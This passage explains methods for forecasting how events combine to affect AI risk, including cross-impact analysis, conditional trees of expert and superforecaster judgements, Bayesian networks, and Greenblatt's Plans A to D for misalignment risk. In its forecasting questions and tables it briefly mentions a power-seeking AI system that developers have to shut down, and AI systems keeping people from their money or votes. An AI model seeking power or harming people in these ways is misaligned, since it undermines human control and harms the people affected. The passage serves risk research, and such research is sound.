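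Players could also invest in an event they wanted. Gordon observes that the best strategy might be to invest in a secondary or even tertiary event that makes the desired event more likely.

The same thing can happen in the invented model. A funder might be able to raise the chance of a treaty directly by one percentage point, or spend the same money raising the chance of good evaluations by 20 points. The direct campaign adds 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 to the chance of a safe outcome. Better evaluations raise the chance of a treaty by 0.20 × (0.26 − 0.04) = 0.044, which adds 0.044 × 0.40 = 0.0176 to the chance of a safe outcome, more than four times as much. A funder who looked only at the gains (0.40 for a treaty, 0.088 for evaluations) would probably choose the direct campaign.

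In 1968, Gordon and a colleague named Hayward programmed the method on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles. It works like this:

1. List the events. Most studies include between 10 and 40.
2. Give each event a starting probability.
3. For each pair of events, score how much one would change the probability of the other. The 1968 scores ran from −10 to +10.
4. Pick an event at random and use a random number to decide whether it happens.
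5. If it happens, adjust the probabilities of the others. Go back to step 4 until every event is decided.
6. Repeat the whole process many times and count how often each event happens.

Each run produces one complete imagined future, so the results preserve the joint distribution.

Gordon illustrates a later version with five events in the chemical industry. At first, declining returns on conventional research have a probability of 20%, and a sixfold expansion in the use of plastics has a probability of 15%. When he treats it as certain that chemists will do much of their research on computers, the probability of declining returns falls to 13% and that of the plastics expansion falls to 14%. This reverses the ranking of the two events, although he changed neither probability directly.

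### Starting probabilities and the order of events

Some experts give each event a starting probability that assumes none of the others has happened, and let the computer add the interactions. Others give starting probabilities that already account for the interactions. An analyst who mistakes one kind for the other will count the effect of a warning shot on a treaty twice or leave some of it out.

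The random order causes another problem if the impacts run in only one direction. In a program like the 1968 one, a treaty might start with a probability of 0.05, which a warning shot raises to 0.30. In half the runs, the program decides the treaty before the warning shot, so the warning shot can't affect it. Across all runs, the treaty happens 10% of the time instead of 15%. The obvious remedy is to decide causes before their effects. Researchers noticed the general problem early, and *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (Amara, 1972) offered a "calculus for sequence-dependent events".

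Gordon's later version deals with much of the problem by letting each event change the other's probability. It converts probabilities to odds, P/(1 − P), and multiplies them by one ratio if the other event happens and by a different ratio if it doesn't. A treaty is evidence of a warning shot, so when a run begins with a treaty, the chance of a warning shot rises from 0.40 to 0.80. With coherent numbers for two events, the treaty happens in 15% of runs whichever event comes first.

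Experts often supply overall and conditional probabilities that contradict each other. Gordon lets the participants decide which judgement to change, and he considers what they learn by doing so to be one of the method's main benefits. He is less sure that the method improves accuracy. At least in some uses, it assumes that people estimate conditional probabilities better than overall ones, an assumption he calls "unproved".

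Considering events only in pairs is a more serious limitation. Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, but collecting judgements about all of them would take far more work. Leaving them out can hide whether two developments are substitutes. In the invented model, a treaty adds nothing to safety once alignment has succeeded. But multiplying the odds of a safe outcome by the ratio for alignment success and then by the ratio for a treaty makes it look as if the treaty raises the probability of a safe outcome from 0.87 to 0.97. This counts part of the treaty's benefit twice, because the treaty's ratio already includes the alignment successes that the treaty brings about.

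A better calculation can't fully fix this, because forecasters lack some of the information it would need. Even if a forecaster knows the correct probability for every pair among a treaty, alignment success and a safe outcome, the treaty could change the chance of safety after alignment success by anywhere from −38 to +14 percentage points.

### Impacts as ratios

Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, use a definition from earlier work by Salo and others, in which the impact of A on B is a ratio:

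impact = P(B|A) / P(B)

A warning shot doubles the chance of a treaty in the invented model, since 0.30/0.15 = 2. The impact is the same in the other direction, since a treaty raises the probability of a warning shot from 0.40 to 0.80. Experts therefore need to judge each pair only once. The ratios for all six pairs are:

| | Good evaluations | Treaty | Alignment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 1 | 2 | 1.13 |
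| Good evaluations | | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| Treaty | | | 1.74 |

A ratio of 1 means the two events are independent. The small ratios in the last column come entirely from the treaty, through which warning shots and evaluations help alignment research.

These ratios measure how strongly events are associated, even when the association comes only from a shared cause. In Roponen and Salo's example, a fire sets off both a heat alarm and a smoke alarm.

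Because a probability can't exceed 1, the ratios also have limits, and the ratio for a warning shot can't exceed 1/0.40, or 2.5. The forecaster in the previous section who gave a treaty 0.05 overall and 0.30 after a warning shot implied a ratio of 6, which is above that limit.

Roponen and Salo expect mistakes like this, and their method doesn't require experts to correct every one. A computer keeps each event's overall probability as given and looks for the joint distribution closest to the experts' ratios. It does this by minimising the squared differences between the probabilities the ratios imply for pairs of outcomes and those in the distribution. The analyst can then see which ratio fits worst and ask the experts to reconsider it.

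They tried this with experts on 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces. The experts considered 11 uncertain factors, such as printing costs and access to digital models of spare parts, each with three possible outcomes. They scored the outcomes' effects on each other on a seven-point scale, where the lowest score meant that an outcome became a third as likely and the highest that it became three times as likely. Some scores contradicted each other. For instance, the experts thought that stable growth in the industry would make some level of printing costs more likely and no level less likely, which is impossible because the three levels covered every possibility.

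The corrected distribution gave a 41% chance that printed spare parts would matter little in either peace or war. It gave almost no chance that they would become important if the armed forces had only a few digital models to print from. Roponen and Salo therefore advise starting a library of models soon if the forces want to print parts. Starting the library is a secondary event of the kind that proved useful in Gordon's game.

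Their method still depends partly on order, because it adds one factor at a time and the early ones probably influence the result more. They recommend starting with factors that the later ones don't affect. In the Finnish study, this meant the world industry first, then conditions in Finland, then the armed forces' own choices. Another weakness is that many distributions can fit the same ratios. Their program chooses one close to treating every combination as equally likely, but an analyst can also search for the one that makes a worrying scenario most likely. A forecaster with only pairwise judgements about treaties and alignment should run a similar search before relying on the answer.

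### Asking what would change people's minds

Cross-impact analysis starts with a list of events that somebody has already chosen. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for the events from which forecasters would learn the most about the danger from AI. A *conditional tree* shows how the probability of a final outcome changes as earlier events happen or fail to happen. The final outcome in this paper was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000.

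The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, began the work in 2022 and interviewed 21 experts, mostly worried about AI, and three *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Interviewers usually asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would make the person much more worried, then asked the same for later dates. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question, then roughly 20 minutes on each one that passed this filter.

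McCaslin and colleagues score a question by its *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Write U for extinction and c for the event in the question:

value = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D measures how far the new probability *p* is from the old one, *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

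They then divide by the highest value possible for that person, which is the value of a question whose answer would settle whether extinction will happen. The resulting score is the percentage of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove. An event that is almost certain to happen, or almost certain not to, usually scores low because people expect to learn little from it.

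With a safe outcome in place of extinction, the invented model gives scores of about 45% for alignment success, 6% for a treaty, 0.7% for a warning shot and 0.6% for good evaluations. Ranking the developments by gain gives the same order, but the gaps between them are very different. Alignment success has less than twice the treaty's gain but seven times its score, partly because a treaty is less likely.

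### What the forecasters found informative

For questions resolving by 2030, the project's questions scored on average nine times as high as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance alone). For later questions, the average was eleven times as high, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users choose questions for many reasons besides learning about extinction.

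The table gives some of the average scores. The experts were a separate group of 11, and each rated only some of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, moving freely or using the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
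| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.28% | not asked |
| Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% | not asked |

These scores are weak evidence for a ranking in which warning shots matter most, followed by alignment and then something like a treaty. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which works out at 25% of the maximum score. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant within either group.

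The wording also matters, because an announcement by OpenAI is a much narrower event than alignment progress, and a company could make one without having solved anything. The experts gave their highest score to a broader question about alignment, which the superforecasters ranked well down their list. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the groups also differed in training and in how worried they were initially, so it's unclear what caused the disagreement.

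The score measures only how much people learn from an event, so a high score doesn't mean that the event would help. On average, superforecasters thought extinction would be 2.4 times as likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking system, and the experts thought 1.4 times. In the invented model, by contrast, a warning shot makes people safer because it can lead to a treaty. The forecasts and the model could both be right, since such an incident would also show that developers had failed to control a powerful system, and this bad news could outweigh any benefit from the political response. Forecasters can use the score to choose which events to watch for, but someone deciding which events to bring about needs to know the direction of the effect and have evidence that it is causal.

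The highest-scoring event combines an accident with a poor response to it. An expert who thinks a disaster would lead to strong regulation might not be much more worried after hearing only about the disaster. Ten of the project's 25 alignment questions combined different themes like this. McCaslin and colleagues explain that separate information about each condition doesn't show whether the two strengthen or weaken each other.

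### Rating combinations directly

In most of the study, questions were rated one at a time, but McCaslin and colleagues also measured how the answers to four of them interact. They chose the three most dramatic events in the table (mass deaths, people locked out by AI, and a power-seeking system) and added a fourth, experts concluding that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be feasible. Between February and May 2024, seven superforecasters gave a probability and a risk of extinction for each of the 16 combinations of answers. The form ensured that the probabilities added up to 100%.

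On average, they put the risk of extinction at 0.94%. If all four events happened it would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did it would be 0.3 times as high. Nobody could have found the first figure by multiplying the separate ratings from the main survey. The average increases there were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 times, which multiply to more than 1,400. Applied to that survey's average risk of 0.25%, this would make extinction about 350% likely. (Two of those averages owe a lot to a single person, which makes the result even more absurd.)

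Rating the combinations may also have changed people's minds. Their average risk estimate had been 0.25% in July 2023, and nearly all the increase came from two people, one of whom moved from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the exercise or events in the meantime could explain this.

All four events are dangers, so the survey doesn't show whether a treaty and alignment progress are substitutes. The task took so much work that the experts never rated the combinations. Even single conditional forecasts were hard. Many forecasters at first gave numbers that made extinction together with the event in question more likely than extinction overall, and the survey software had to prompt them to try again.

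Nobody yet knows whether conditional forecasts this far ahead are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same forecasters again after 2030, when the first questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

Later work by the same institute has used events that people can check sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether AI improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates moved closer together once they had also seen one another's. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, an outbreak would be twice as likely. Researchers could test part of that prediction within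 a few years by repeating the trial and asking for new forecasts, without waiting for an outbreak.

### How many numbers a full forecast needs

Each yes-or-no event added to a list doubles the number of possible combinations, so *n* events have 2^*n*. The table compares how many judgements each approach requires.

| Events | One probability each | One ratio per pair | Gordon's conditional probabilities | Causal diagram, up to three direct causes each | Every combination |
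|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 90 | 63 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 380 | 143 | 1,048,575 |
| 40 | 40 | 780 | 1,560 | 303 | about 1.1 trillion |

The forecaster also needs the starting probabilities, which the two columns for pairs don't include. Gordon says of the 40-event version of his method that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

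A *causal diagram* saves a lot of work by leaving out links that don't matter. The forecaster draws an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects, then gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. An event with *k* direct causes needs 2^*k* probabilities, however many other events there are. A diagram with these probabilities attached is a *Bayesian network* if no chain of arrows leads back to its starting event.

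In the invented model, arrows run from warning shots and evaluations to a treaty, and from a treaty to alignment success. Warning shots and evaluations need one probability each, a treaty needs four and alignment success needs two, for a total of eight instead of the 15 in a full joint distribution. A safe outcome depends directly on a treaty and alignment success, so it adds four, for a total of 12 instead of 31. Unlike a set of ratios, these probabilities keep the information that warning shots and evaluations are complements and that a treaty and alignment success are substitutes.

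The Finnish study needed this saving because its 11 factors had 177,147 combinations. When Roponen and Salo tried to fit every combination at once, their computers ran out of memory at tens of thousands of combinations. Once the experts had marked which factors were directly relevant to one another, a laptop completed the calculation in 3.9 seconds.

A forecaster who leaves out an arrow assumes that one development has no direct effect on another, which may be false. The invented model has no arrow from warning shots to alignment success, so in the model an accident helps alignment research only by making a treaty more likely. A real accident might also persuade companies to hire more safety researchers. Adding that arrow would require only two more numbers, so forecasters who are unsure about a link can usually include it.

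Two events without an arrow between them can still become related when people learn about a third event. In the model, warning shots and good evaluations are independent, but a treaty never happens without at least one of them. Anyone who learns that there is a treaty and there was no warning shot can therefore be certain that there are good evaluations.

A loop like the one between evaluations and treaties needs separate entries for evaluations before and after the treaty. Dating everything can soon make the diagram large again, so it makes sense to start with the decision someone has to make and include only what could change it.

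### Ranking bundles and plans

A person deciding what to fund only needs to compare the sets of measures they could pay for, not rank every possible future. Todd's list of 11 priorities has 2,048 possible subsets, but a donor who can support three priorities has only 165 sets to consider and can probably dismiss most of them quickly.

The best choice can also depend on what has already happened. Suppose a funder using the invented model can either make good evaluations certain or raise the chance of alignment success by five percentage points, with or without a treaty. The table shows how much each option would add to the chance of a safe outcome.

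| | No warning shot | Warning shot | Average, if a warning shot is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evaluations | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| Alignment research | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.110 | 0.079 |

Evaluations add more on average, so a standalone ranking would put them first, but alignment research is the better choice in the 60% of futures without a warning shot. A funder who can wait would do better to pay for evaluations after a warning shot and for alignment research otherwise. This plan adds 0.6 × 0.039 + 0.4 × 0.080, or about 0.055, which is more than either measure adds alone. It works only if there is still time to build good evaluations after the warning shot. If they take years to build, the funder has to choose earlier and may do better to pay for evaluations, which add 0.044 on average.

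In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts plans by the level of political will and considers what people could do with the time it gives them. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly under control. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading AI company to use its own lead of two to nine months, and aims for a quick and perhaps "janky" handover to AI systems. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and hardly any institutional support. Plan E is for situations with even less political will.

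The letters order the circumstances from the most political will to the least, not by how likely each plan is. Someone inside a company can't choose Plan A just because it comes first, but they can find the plan that fits their situation and rank the available measures within it. This avoids some of the confusion from shared causes, because it compares measures taken under similar political conditions.

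At the 7% annual chance of solving alignment used in an earlier example, researchers would have a 52% chance of success over the ten years of Plan A, 7–20% over the shorter period of Plan B and 1–5% over the even shorter period of Plan C. The Plan C estimate is probably too low, since AI systems might do years of research in a few months. Still, the differences may help explain why a company with six months would look for a different kind of solution from a government with ten years, instead of working through the same list faster.

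Political will can change, though, and some measures are valuable mainly because they might change it. A warning shot could move the world from Plan C to Plan B, and a workable way to verify a treaty could make Plan A possible. A forecast that holds political will fixed undervalues such measures. A better forecast would estimate how likely each set of circumstances is with and without the measure, and how likely a safe outcome is under the best plan for each. For example, if preparing verification raised the chance of Plan A's circumstances by two percentage points at the expense of Plan C's, and the chance of safety were 0.7 under Plan A and 0.3 under Plan C, the work would add 0.02 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.008 to the overall chance of safety. A company carrying out Plan C would miss this benefit if it compared only the measures that help within its own few months.
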